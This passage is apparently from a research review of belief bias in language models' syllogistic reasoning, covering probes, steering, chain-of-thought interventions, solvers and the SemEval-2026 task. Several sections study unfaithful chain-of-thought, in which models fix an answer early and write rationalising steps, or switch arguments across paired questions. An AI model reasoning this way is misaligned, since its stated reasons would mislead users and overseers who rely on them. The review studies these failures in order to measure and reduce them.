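They attribute this to belief bias in other attention heads, which they say contaminates the circuit, but the result doesn't quite fit that explanation. If the other heads had only added bias against "blond", removing their influence should have made the model better at choosing it. The failure to recover suggests that some of those heads were helping the model reach the unbelievable answer.

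A separate test gives better evidence that word meaning influences the model's choice. Changing only the subject, such as "pilots", should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people", because the same answer follows for any subject. When the terms were letters, changing the subject made no difference on average. When they were words, it reduced the preference for the correct answer by an average of 0.66, measured in the model's raw scores for each word, though the effect varied widely between items (standard deviation 1.27). This result shows that knowledge about the words affected the choice, but not that the model was judging whether the conclusion was true.

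The circuit also had limits as an account of logic. Of 15 valid forms of syllogism, it was both necessary and sufficient for all four on which GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate. The model did very badly on some of the others, with 4% accuracy on the worst. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Pythia models they tested, and a variant in two small Qwen2.5 models, where the suppression happened at the last token. None of the models wrote out reasoning steps, and all the arguments were valid, so the study can't show how a model comes to accept an invalid argument like the one about cows. It does show that a mechanism that works on bare letters can operate alongside knowledge about the words, and both can affect the same answer.

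### Why models might link the two

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so a model could learn to associate validity with truth.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a parallel case, in which a one-layer toy model learned a direction for truth just by predicting text. The model used this direction to adjust its confidence in a second piece of information according to whether the first was true, which is useful when true statements tend to appear together. The result shows how a representation of truth can arise without anyone labelling statements as true or false.

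The conjecture fits the tendency of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B to reject valid arguments with false conclusions, since such arguments should be rare in training text, though some do appear there. A proof by contradiction reasons validly from a false assumption to an impossible result, and logic textbooks use absurd examples to make the same point as the whales argument. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. Researchers could do so by training small models on texts that differ only in how often valid arguments have false premises, then comparing the content effect and the alignment of the two vectors across the models.

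## Whether the answer is settled before the steps are written

A believable conclusion could settle a model's verdict before the model writes any steps, or it could lead the model to write a faulty step that produces the verdict. Only the first is rationalisation. To establish it, researchers have to show that the answer was fixed early and that the steps did not change it.

Being able to predict a model's answer before it writes the steps does not show that the steps rationalise that answer. The model may already have had a correct answer that the steps then confirmed, or only a tendency towards an answer that the steps could still have changed. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying people long before anyone tested language models.

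### How people justify their answers

In 1975 Wason and Evans gave people two versions of the selection task, in which participants choose cards to turn over to test a rule (described in Lucas's 2007 thesis on the task). The first rule was "if A then 3" and the second "if A then not 3". People tended to choose the A and the 3 under both rules. That choice is wrong for the first rule, because only an A paired with some other number could break it, and right for the second, because an A paired with a 3 would break it.

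In their explanations, they talked about proving the first rule true and the second rule false. Since the choice was the same either way, Wason and Evans concluded that people unconsciously picked the cards named in the rule and then rationalised the choice. On this account, even people who gave a correct answer with a correct explanation had not reached the answer through the reasoning they described.

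Evans and Wason (1976) then gave separate groups different solutions, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People found reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident in those reasons. This shows how easily people can defend an answer they did not work out, but it doesn't show that they do this when they choose an answer themselves.

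Later experiments suggest that reasoning does affect some choices. Lucas reports that when Feeney and Handley added a second rule, "if L then 3", fewer people chose the 3, apparently because they now considered what might be on its other side. People picked the named cards slightly more often when Roberts and Newton allowed them only two seconds per card than when they had time to think.

The belief-bias experiments of Evans and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because the researchers recorded what people said about each syllogism, including whether they mentioned both premises and whether they brought in irrelevant information. The most useful cases are valid arguments with implausible conclusions, on which people were divided. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 people who accepted such an argument and explained their answer mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19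 who rejected it. Four of those who accepted it brought in irrelevant information, compared with 14 of those who rejected it.

One reading is that people who reasoned from the premises got the right answer. Another is that people already had an answer and cited whatever supported it, which for an implausible conclusion could only be the premises. Thinking aloud while solving the problem produced much the same pattern as explaining afterwards, but people thinking aloud can also settle on an answer before they start to talk.

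*Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that, in the 1983 recordings, belief bias was associated with mentioning the conclusion first and better logic with mentioning the premises first. But the same person apparently followed logic on one problem and belief on the next. In the third experiment, each person judged two valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. There is therefore little reason to expect a language model to follow only logic or only belief.

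*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues that people process belief and logic in parallel, so belief doesn't have to come first, and that they need extra time when the two disagree. The evidence is how long people spend looking at each part of a problem.

### Reading the answer before the first step

Researchers can interrupt a language model's reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off traces after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the answer had stopped changing well before the end, they treated the remaining steps as post-hoc. They pointed out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model may write down the same reasons that led it to the answer.

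Cox and colleagues looked for the answer even earlier, in the model's activations before it had written a single step. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism
- whether a social action is acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
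- whether a statement follows from a description of how three objects are ordered

Each prompt contained four solved examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the model's activations at the final colon. Using 500 questions for each task, they computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity. They measured how well this direction predicted the model's eventual answers to 500 new questions. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

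They also altered the steps in 50 correct answers for each model and task. In one test they replaced the steps with an ellipsis. In the other they had GPT-5 make small changes so that the steps implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

| Task | AUC before the steps | Accuracy gain from steps (points) | Answers changed by removing steps (%) | Answers changed by misleading steps (%) |
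|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social actions | 0.99–1.00 | 0 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms and social actions, the probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly. Its AUC on anachronisms was 0.99 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which got only 67% of those questions right. A probe that tracked the correct answer would have scored far lower, so this one was also predicting the model's mistakes.

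Answers to logical deduction questions, the task closest to a syllogism, were the hardest to predict. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out more of these answers while writing the steps, which fits the gain in accuracy from writing them. But the steps helped almost as much with the sport questions, where the AUC was above 0.9 for four of the five models. Writing steps can therefore improve accuracy even when a model's answers are predictable beforehand.

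Replacing the steps with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues treat this as the most direct evidence that the answers did not depend on the steps. But the test is less direct than it looks, because its results don't always match what the models did when asked for an immediate answer. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 83.2% of the time with steps and 72.4% without. At least 13% of the answers it got right with steps must have been wrong without them, yet the ellipsis changed none of the 50 answers. For Gemma 2 9B on sport, the same comparison implies that at most 25% should change, but the ellipsis changed 52%.

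This may be because the prompts differed. The removal test kept the solved examples with their reasoning, while the immediate-answer test used examples without it. An ellipsis where the examples had reasoning may also have disrupted the model's answers. Either way, the removal rates only roughly measure how much the steps mattered.

The misleading steps are the best evidence that answers are not fixed in advance. On anachronisms, where the probe was nearly perfect and the models hardly needed the steps, contrary steps changed more than half of the answers in every model. An answer that was available early could therefore still change. This rarely happened in normal use, presumably because the steps the models wrote rarely supported a different answer.

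### What steering adds

To test whether their probe's direction could change answers, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations, or subtracted it, at every token the model generated. They compared this with equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to it, because a strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which would flip about half of its yes-or-no answers. The probe's direction consistently flipped more answers than the random ones, especially in the two largest models, where random pushes had less effect.

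As in the Messi and sports car traces, the steered models often invented premises or drew conclusions that did not follow. Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show the models' reasoning had not simply collapsed, since choosing a falsehood that supports a particular answer takes some competence. They also argue that the non-sequiturs show steering did not work only by changing the steps, since the steps in those cases still supported the original answer.

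Neither pattern establishes rationalisation. If steering makes a model write that Messi plays basketball, that false premise may itself cause the wrong answer. The non-sequiturs are stronger evidence, but Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they were still steering when the model wrote its final answer. The steering may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes", whatever answer it had reached earlier. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate the two explanations, but they leave that to future work. More than half of a sample of 200 traces also fitted neither pattern, because they combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

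Results differed for GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested. The probe predicted its answers less well on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed hardly any more answers than a random push did, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. The researchers suggest that reasoning models settle more of their answers during the written steps. Consistent with this, the same model had almost no belief bias in Poddar and colleagues' tests. But a failure to steer one model with one method is weak evidence, because the relevant information may lie in a direction the method did not find.

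Cox and colleagues' probe seems to have detected general concepts such as "impossible" rather than labels for the answer. These concepts were the closest matches when they converted the probe's direction into words. A sense that something is impossible is a good basis for answering questions about anachronisms or sport, but on a syllogism it would often be the belief bias itself. A probe that predicted verdicts on ordinary syllogisms might therefore be detecting only how plausible the conclusion is.

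### Strong beliefs shape the steps and their use

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's initial belief without looking at its activations. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each assigned to every option before any reasoning. For n options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they calculated the normalised entropy:

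entropy = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it gives every option the same probability. With two options, it is 0.47 for a 90/10 split and 0.08 for a 99/1 split. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours one answer, which may be right or wrong. A second measure compares the probability of the correct option with that of the most probable wrong one, to identify questions on which the model initially strongly favours a wrong answer.

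They then treated CoT as two stages, in which the model first writes steps and then uses them to choose an answer. They took a majority vote of four other language models to determine which answer the steps supported. Most of the detailed results come from Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions.

When the model strongly preferred one answer before writing its steps, the steps were shorter and more likely to support that answer. They concentrated on explaining it and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. When Mistral-7B started out confident in a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong too. It mostly gave the answer its steps supported, but the more confident it had been in a wrong answer, the more often its steps supported a wrong answer.

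So the bias was already in the steps. The model may have settled on an answer first and then generated steps to justify it, or its beliefs may have affected which facts it recalled, and its answer then depended on those facts. To test how a model responds to steps that weren't shaped by its own beliefs, Wan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B reasoning written by OLMo2-7B, and vice versa. They used only cases where the steps were sufficient to support an answer but contradicted the receiving model's first choice. The table shows how often the receiving model gave the answer that the steps supported.

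| Questions | Receiving model | Strong belief (%) | Intermediate (%) | Weak belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50 | 64 | 78 |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51 | 72 | 83 |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | 42 | 43 | 57 |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | 38 | 57 | 70 |

A strong initial belief therefore seems to influence the answer directly as well as through the steps. The score measures agreement with the other model's reasoning, not correctness, so resisting the steps was not always a mistake. But even models with strong beliefs gave up their first choice in 38% to 51% of cases.

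The correlations between belief and the style of the steps need to be interpreted with more caution. Wan and colleagues averaged similar questions together before calculating them, which removes noise but usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for individual questions. Questions the model is confident about may also differ in other ways from those it is uncertain about, such as needing less explanation.

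The questions were also mostly about everyday knowledge, so the model had to supply the facts itself. One comparison used the same questions with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. Writing steps raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 points without the facts and 7.4 points with them, and Llama3-8B's by 2.6 and 5.7 points. OLMo2-7B showed a small difference in the other direction. A syllogism also supplies everything the model needs, so prior beliefs may influence the steps less than they do in CommonsenseQA.

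### Opposite questions, same answer

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning may change to fit the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this in ordinary questions, without planting hints or editing the reasoning. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction.

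In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it reasoned that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other, and wrongly answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second. A reader who saw only one of the two arguments might find it persuasive.

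Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in a pair from 15 models. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to say yes, or no, to questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous despite their checks. This is higher than the lowest rates, so some of the pairs flagged for those models may reflect unclear questions.

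The contradictions may come from a preference for "yes" or "no", but the wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then produce the answer. In about half of the flagged pairs, the only inconsistency the researchers identified was in the facts, such as different release dates for the same film. In a median of 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, as Gemini did, which a difference in recall can't explain. Probes also detected some of the preference in the activations before the reasoning began. Even so, Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not definitively established the direction of causation.

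These preferences concern the answer "yes" or "no" for a type of question, not the plausibility of a conclusion. But the method would also work for syllogisms, using pairs of arguments with the same form, such as the roses and mice arguments. If a model rejected the mice argument by explaining why the form is invalid, but accepted the roses argument by appealing to the meaning of "flower", it would be changing its standard of proof to suit the conclusion.

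### Changing a reasoning model's trace midway

Reasoning models write much longer traces, which gives them more chances to abandon an early answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how much such traces matter by changing them. They took correct traces from nine reasoning models and stopped each at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph or the start of an argument about something else. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times.

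The models usually recovered from the changes. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer for nearly all the problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Changes near the start did more damage than later ones.

Recovery from a wrong step doesn't by itself show when the answer was settled, because a model that had fixed its answer in advance and ignored its steps would still give that answer. But what these models wrote next suggests that they did respond to the trace. After being given a false fact, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Normally about 15% of sentences in the traces expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most of the changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

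The paraphrasing results are better evidence that the steps mattered. When another model rewrote a trace without changing its content, most expressions of doubt disappeared. The original model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. If the answer had been fixed from the start, rewording the steps should have made little difference.

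On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after a change to the reasoning helped much more with some changes than with others. For changes made 10% of the way through, it raised the share of problems with mostly correct continuations by 20.5 points when the change introduced an unrelated topic, but by less than 1 point when it introduced a wrong step. A general prompt to doubt seems to do little to help a model notice a specific logical error.

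Recovery depended more on which model continued the trace than on which model started it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% to 99% of cases, including those where it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model recovered in only 65% to 68% of cases, whichever model had started the trace. A capable model can apparently rework a problem despite a bad start.

The study is seriously limited as evidence on belief bias because, although its logic problems include formal fallacies, von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved. This makes sense for measuring recovery, since any later error must come from the change or from chance. But it also removes the cases in which a model had chosen a plausible answer over the logically correct one. The results therefore don't show that a model would give up a believable wrong answer, even if it returns to a correct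 one after a bad step.

### How often plausibility could have settled the verdict

On belief-conflict items, judging by plausibility gives the wrong answer, so the error rate limits how often rationalisation can occur. Bertolazzi and colleagues' published accuracies imply that, with written steps, their ten models were wrong on roughly 8% of these items on average. Plausibility can therefore have fixed the verdict in advance on at most about 8% of them, and probably fewer, since some of the errors must have had other causes.

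The limit doesn't apply to belief-consistent items. On these, a model that chose its answer by plausibility would be right, and a correct proof written afterwards would hide the real reason for the choice. Models could even settle on an answer early more often on these items, because logic and plausibility support the same answer.

The same experiments show that steps can change a model's immediate answer. Qwen2.5-7B's 42-point gain on valid arguments with implausible conclusions means that its answers with and without steps differed on at least 42% of them. Because the prompts were different, the immediate answer may not be exactly the one the model would have given just before it began its steps. But if implausibility initially biased the model towards rejecting these arguments, the steps often overcame that bias.

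### A more decisive test

Probing and editing traces on belief-conflict syllogisms would directly test whether a model settles its answer before writing the steps. Researchers would first need a probe that predicts the verdict without relying on plausibility. They could train it on arguments made of invented words, whose conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable, and check that it also works on real words when logic and belief disagree. A second probe would track plausibility. Applying both probes before the first step and after each sentence would show when a verdict first appeared and whether it later changed.

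The researchers would then edit the traces. In the cows trace, for example, they could delete the statement that a bird is not a mammal and have the model continue, discarding any continuation that restored it. If the model still classified the argument as valid but gave a different reason, that would be good evidence that the verdict did not depend on the deleted step. If it now answered that the premises were insufficient, the verdict had depended on that step, even though the step was a bad one.

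The possible explanations predict different results on a belief-conflict item:

| Explanation | Verdict predicted by the probe | After deleting the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility fixed the verdict early | Wrong from the start | Still wrong, with new reasons |
| Plausibility led to a bad step | Unclear or correct until that step | Often becomes correct |
| The steps corrected an early leaning | Wrong at first, then correct | Often becomes wrong again |
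| The first guess was correct | Correct from the start | Still correct |

A model that works out the answer again after an edit would be hard to distinguish from one that kept its original answer throughout, so both probe readings and edits are needed. Steering would also help, provided it stopped before the final answer. Pushing the activations towards "plausible" only before the first step would show whether an early representation of the conclusion as true persists through a full written argument.

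Cox and colleagues had most of the tools needed to test whether a believable answer is settled before the steps are written, but none of their four tasks included problems where logic and belief conflict. Their closest task used descriptions such as three books on a shelf, where no order is more believable than another. Von Recum and colleagues' method of having a model continue an altered trace would provide the remaining tools if it were applied to wrong answers as well as right ones.

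## Methods that separate logical form from content

If real-world content misleads models while they write their steps, removing it should help where ordinary CoT falls short. The simplest way is to replace the nouns with letters, so that no conclusion is believable or unbelievable. Maraia and colleagues did this for all their English syllogisms. Their six models averaged a BPA of 86 on the lettered versions. On the original wording, they averaged 58 when answering directly and 72 with written steps.

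This supports the diagnosis, but BPA rises when bias disappears even if accuracy hardly changes. Going by the published figures, Qwen-2.5-7B was right a little over 80% of the time with real words and 83% of the time with letters. It still rejected 28% of the valid lettered arguments, while Mistral-7B accepted 29% of the invalid lettered ones. Plausibility can't explain these errors, so a model also needs to get better at logic, or something else has to do the logic for it.

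### Translating an argument for a solver

A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. A language model can translate an argument into formulas and leave the inference to the solver. Akinfaderin and Diallo processed one argument this way whose premises are that there are no humans who are not made of glass and that everything made of glass is indestructible. Its conclusion is that some indestructible things are humans. The argument is valid, although its conclusion is absurd.

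1. The double negative means that all humans are made of glass. In letters, all H are G, all G are I, therefore some I are H.
2. The premises become ∀x(H(x) → G(x)) and ∀x(G(x) → I(x)), where ∀x means "for every x". The conclusion is ∃x(I(x) ∧ H(x)), where ∃x means "there is an x" and ∧ means "and". The system also adds ∃x H(x), because it assumes that humans exist.
3. The solver combines the premises with the denial of the conclusion, that nothing is both I and H. But there is at least one human, who must be made of glass and therefore indestructible, so something is both I and H. The formulas can't all be true, and the argument is valid.

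In the actual run, the language model mistranslated the double negative as "no humans are made of glass". The solver could then satisfy all the formulas with a human who isn't made of glass and an indestructible glass object that isn't human. It correctly returned "invalid" for those formulas, but the original argument was valid.

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, kept the written steps but used a theorem prover to restrict them. With their tool, LogicGuide, the model first writes the premises in a formal notation. Whenever it begins an inference, the prover lists every statement that follows in one step, and the model must choose one of them. It then restates the inference in ordinary English and continues.

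The test used syllogisms written by Dasgupta and colleagues and three models that are now old: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B. Without the tool, all three tended to call arguments with believable conclusions valid, and judged only about half of those arguments correctly (60% for GPT-3.5 Turbo). With the tool, the two GPT models were close to 100% correct whether the conclusions were believable, unbelievable or made of nonsense words. LLaMA 13B reached only 60% to 77%, often because it confused "some X are Y" with "all X are Y" when translating.

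The GPT models could therefore translate sentences accurately even when they judged the arguments badly, which suggests that plausibility mostly affected their inferences rather than their translations. Ozeki and colleagues' results with GPT-4 also suggest this, since most of its errors came after a correct translation.

Certified steps did not always lead to a correct answer. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to decide whether Sam was luminous. According to the premises, Sam was a snake, and the model correctly derived that Sam was also a sheep. It then wrote, "This contradicts the fact that Sam is a snake", and stopped without an answer. No premise ruled out a snake being a sheep. As in the cows trace, the model had added a true fact about animals, but here it used the fact to reject a good step rather than to support a bad one. Poesia and colleagues call such cases occasional and give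 no count.

In 2025, Ranaldi, Valentino and Freitas proposed quasi-symbolic CoT, a lighter method in which the model writes partly symbolic steps without translating the whole problem into logic. Maraia and colleagues place it among methods that separate variables and relations from surface content. It suits problems that are hard to formalise fully, but the model still draws the inferences itself, so nothing guarantees that each step follows.

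### The 2026 competition

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, set this problem as a task in 2026. Entrants received 960 English syllogisms for training, divided roughly equally among the four kinds. The four subtasks covered English and a set of twelve languages, each with and without irrelevant premises. The wording varied more than in most earlier tests, with phrasings such as "every canine falls under the category of mammals".

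The competition's definition of content effect differs from the CE of Bertolazzi and colleagues. It averages two quantities, writing A for accuracy, V and I for valid and invalid, and P and N for plausible and implausible:

cross-plausibility effect = ½ × ( |A(VP) − A(VN)| + |A(IP) − A(IN)| )

intra-plausibility effect = ½ × ( |A(VP) − A(IP)| + |A(VN) − A(IN)| )

Only the cross-plausibility effect compares plausible with implausible conclusions. The other effect compares valid with invalid arguments, so it also measures any general preference for one verdict. A program that answered "invalid" every time would have a content effect of 50 points here and a CE of zero.

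The difference matters for Akinfaderin and Diallo's results. When the solver decided every case, accuracy was 74.7% and believability made almost no difference, even though the competition's content effect of 26.3 suggests a severe bias. The system was right on 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. On invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. These give a CE of about −2 points. Translation errors made the system reject valid arguments.

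Their final system used the solver only when five combinations of model and prompt split three to two. This raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3% and lowered the competition's content effect from 3.4 to 2.9. The CE calculated from the published accuracies was already below one point without the solver, so there was little belief bias left to remove. They also used the competition's definition when they reported that the content effect rose for Llama 4 Maverick when its examples included steps, so the rise may reflect a stronger preference for one verdict.

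*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* gives the clearest comparison between a solver and a prompted model. The same small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, either translated each argument for a theorem prover or judged it directly. The table gives results on 500 of the training arguments.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Competition content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, prover decides | 95.8 | 2.3 |
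| Model reasons about the English argument | 84.2 | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas itself | 79.2 | 20.2 |

The formulas still used words as labels, such as bird(x), so the model could have been responding to their meaning. But much of the gap may be due to an unstated assumption rather than plausibility. The competition followed Aristotle in assuming that every class has members, and nine of the 24 valid forms of syllogism depend on this. The researchers added the assumption for the prover but didn't mention it in their prompts for the other two methods.

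Suppose a model's only mistake was to allow empty classes. If the valid arguments were spread evenly across the 24 valid forms, the model would reject 37.5% of them. Its accuracy would be about 81% and its content effect about 19, close to the 79.2% and 20.2 in the table. An equally accurate model that erred only on belief-conflict items would have a content effect of about 42. The match makes belief bias a less likely explanation for most of the errors, though it doesn't prove that the tested model allowed empty classes.

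Accuracy fell to 86% when the model wrote directly in the prover's own syntax instead of LaTeX, a common notation for mathematics, because 18% of the formulas had syntax errors. Other errors came from ambiguous English. The system interpreted "It is not true that any flower is a plant" as meaning that not all flowers are plants, but in the competition it meant that no flowers are plants. In another case, the model introduced a new label, "noncomputer", instead of writing "not a computer", so the prover could not connect it with the premise about computers.

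Even a small content effect sharply lowers the official score, and the test set had only 191 English arguments. On a set that small, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, which would cut its score from 98 to about 45. Only four submissions had a content effect significantly different from that of a simulated unbiased system.

The perfect scores also need careful interpretation. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, scored 100 on the English subtask by converting each argument to its logical form and looking that up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small classifiers on artificial syllogisms covering all 256 possible forms. They scored 100 on three of the four subtasks without using a solver or written steps. On the English subtask,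 the classifier was perfect even without the extra training penalties designed to reduce bias.

A system can therefore ignore content without writing any reasoning if it has learned to recognise a fixed set of forms. That doesn't show that it could handle a new form. Even on familiar forms, the accuracy of Shaikh and colleagues' system fell to 89% when the arguments were in twelve languages and included irrelevant premises.

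### Changing the model's activations

Steering tests the diagnosis by changing the model's activations. Validity and plausibility partly share a direction in the activations, so Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to push the model away from plausibility. They took the model's average activations when it judged whether arguments were valid and subtracted its average activations when it judged whether statements were true. They multiplied the result, which they called the task-difference vector, by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one layer while the model judged syllogisms without written steps.

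In Qwen2.5-32B, CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. If the four kinds of item counted equally, accuracy must have risen by about 14 points on belief-conflict items and fallen by about 13 on belief-consistent items. The model may have lost the help that plausibility gave it on belief-consistent items, or the intervention may have impaired the model's logical reasoning while reducing its bias.

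Written steps lowered this model's CE about as much, but they also raised its accuracy by 13 points. Improving the logic and removing the influence of content are therefore different achievements, even when CE looks much the same. (The steered accuracy of 96.7% published for Qwen3-14B would be a counterexample, but it is identical to a figure given for the same model with written steps and may be a misprint.)

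The vector may also work simply as a strong reminder to judge the argument instead of the statement, since it contains every average difference between the two tasks, including the presence of premises and the wording of the question. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose the layer based on its results, apparently using the same arguments on which they reported those results, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new arguments.

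Valentino and colleagues built their vector from the difference between activations that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the content effect, by the competition's definition, fell from 5.4 to 1.0 points, and accuracy rose by one point. Accuracy rose much more in Llama 3.2 1B, from 58% to 74%. But the method did not help two of the eight models when the prompt contained no solved examples.

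When they varied the strength of the vector, pushing one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and pushing the other way improved it on invalid ones, so the vector was at least partly controlling the verdict. For each new argument, they then found the training arguments with the most similar activations and chose the direction of the push according to whether most of them were valid. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two unresponsive models, this raised accuracy from 78% to 93% and reduced the content effect from 17.5 to 4.0.

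This method relies on a second classifier, trained with the correct labels, to determine which answer to push the model towards. It shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model wasn't using well, but not that the model began to reason independently of content.

Maraia and colleagues' method raises the same problem. They trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict from a model's activation on an ordinary syllogism what the activation would be if letters replaced the syllogism's terms. The model reads the argument once so that the Abstractors can make their prediction, then again with the prediction blended into several middle layers. With this steering, average BPA in English rose to 97.

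If the Abstractors only removed content, the steered models should have done about as well as they did on lettered arguments. In English, all six did better, by 4% to 17%. The training could explain this. When a model had misjudged a lettered argument, the researchers used a similar one that it had judged correctly as the target instead. They also trained each network to move away from arguments of the opposite validity. So the Abstractors learned which verdict to favour as well as how to remove content, and the researchers tested them on the same 24 forms used in training.

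In a further experiment, Maraia and colleagues trained separate networks for valid and invalid arguments and used the correct answer to choose between them. Accuracy was about 100% in the better-resourced languages. A strong enough intervention could evidently produce either verdict, and the difficulty was knowing which was right.

### Training on form instead of content

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a specific task. It changes the model's weights, so no intervention is needed when the model runs. In 2024, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi fine-tuned models on syllogisms that used invented words, so the models could not rely on plausibility. According to Valentino and colleagues, this improved accuracy but did not fully remove the effect of believable content.

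Maraia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on English syllogisms, using both versions with words as terms and versions with letters. They trained the models to give only the verdict. The table shows BPA averaged across the three models. All rows except direct answers use the same third of the data.

| Method | English | Six other well-resourced languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
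|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 44.3 | 38.9 | 49.9 |
| Written steps | 61.9 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Abstractors | 96.0 | 84.3 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.1 | 85.4 | 66.9 |

Fine-tuning and steering did equally well on average, and far better than the stepwise method. But the stepwise method was the only one that used no labelled syllogisms, so part of the difference is due to training. Both trained methods transferred well from English to languages such as French and Chinese, and much less well to the three languages with little training text. Maraia and colleagues attribute this to the original models' poorer representations of those languages, which steering can redirect but not improve.

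A common training method has a model solve problems and then trains it on the solutions that reached the right answer. In a true-or-false task, many bad arguments reach the right answer by luck, so this method can train the model on bad reasoning. Poesia and colleagues found that LLaMA 13B did not improve meaningfully when trained on its own correct but unguided solutions. When they kept only correct solutions whose inferences LogicGuide had certified, its accuracy on new problems rose from 72% to as much as 86%.

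The benefit also extended beyond problems that are easy to formalise. Without LogicGuide, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 52.5% of reading and logic questions from standardised exams correctly. After training on 120 of its own correct solutions, and still without LogicGuide during the test, it scored 58.3% if those solutions were unguided and 65% if they were guided. Training on better reasoning steps therefore seems to help with new kinds of argument, which a table of valid forms and a classifier trained on syllogisms are not designed to handle.

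### When content should count

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so users of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can't apply it themselves. Solvers work with any model that can translate reliably, but Poesia and colleagues note that ordinary language is often too ambiguous to formalise faithfully. They expect the approach to suit areas with a more systematic logical structure, such as law.

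Removing content can also make answers worse. When Maraia and colleagues tested their steered models on exam questions, accuracy on factual subjects such as geography and biology fell sharply as steering strength increased. Accuracy on formal logic and abstract algebra was less affected but did not improve overall. At the strengths that worked best on syllogisms, the models' general ability to predict text declined only slightly.

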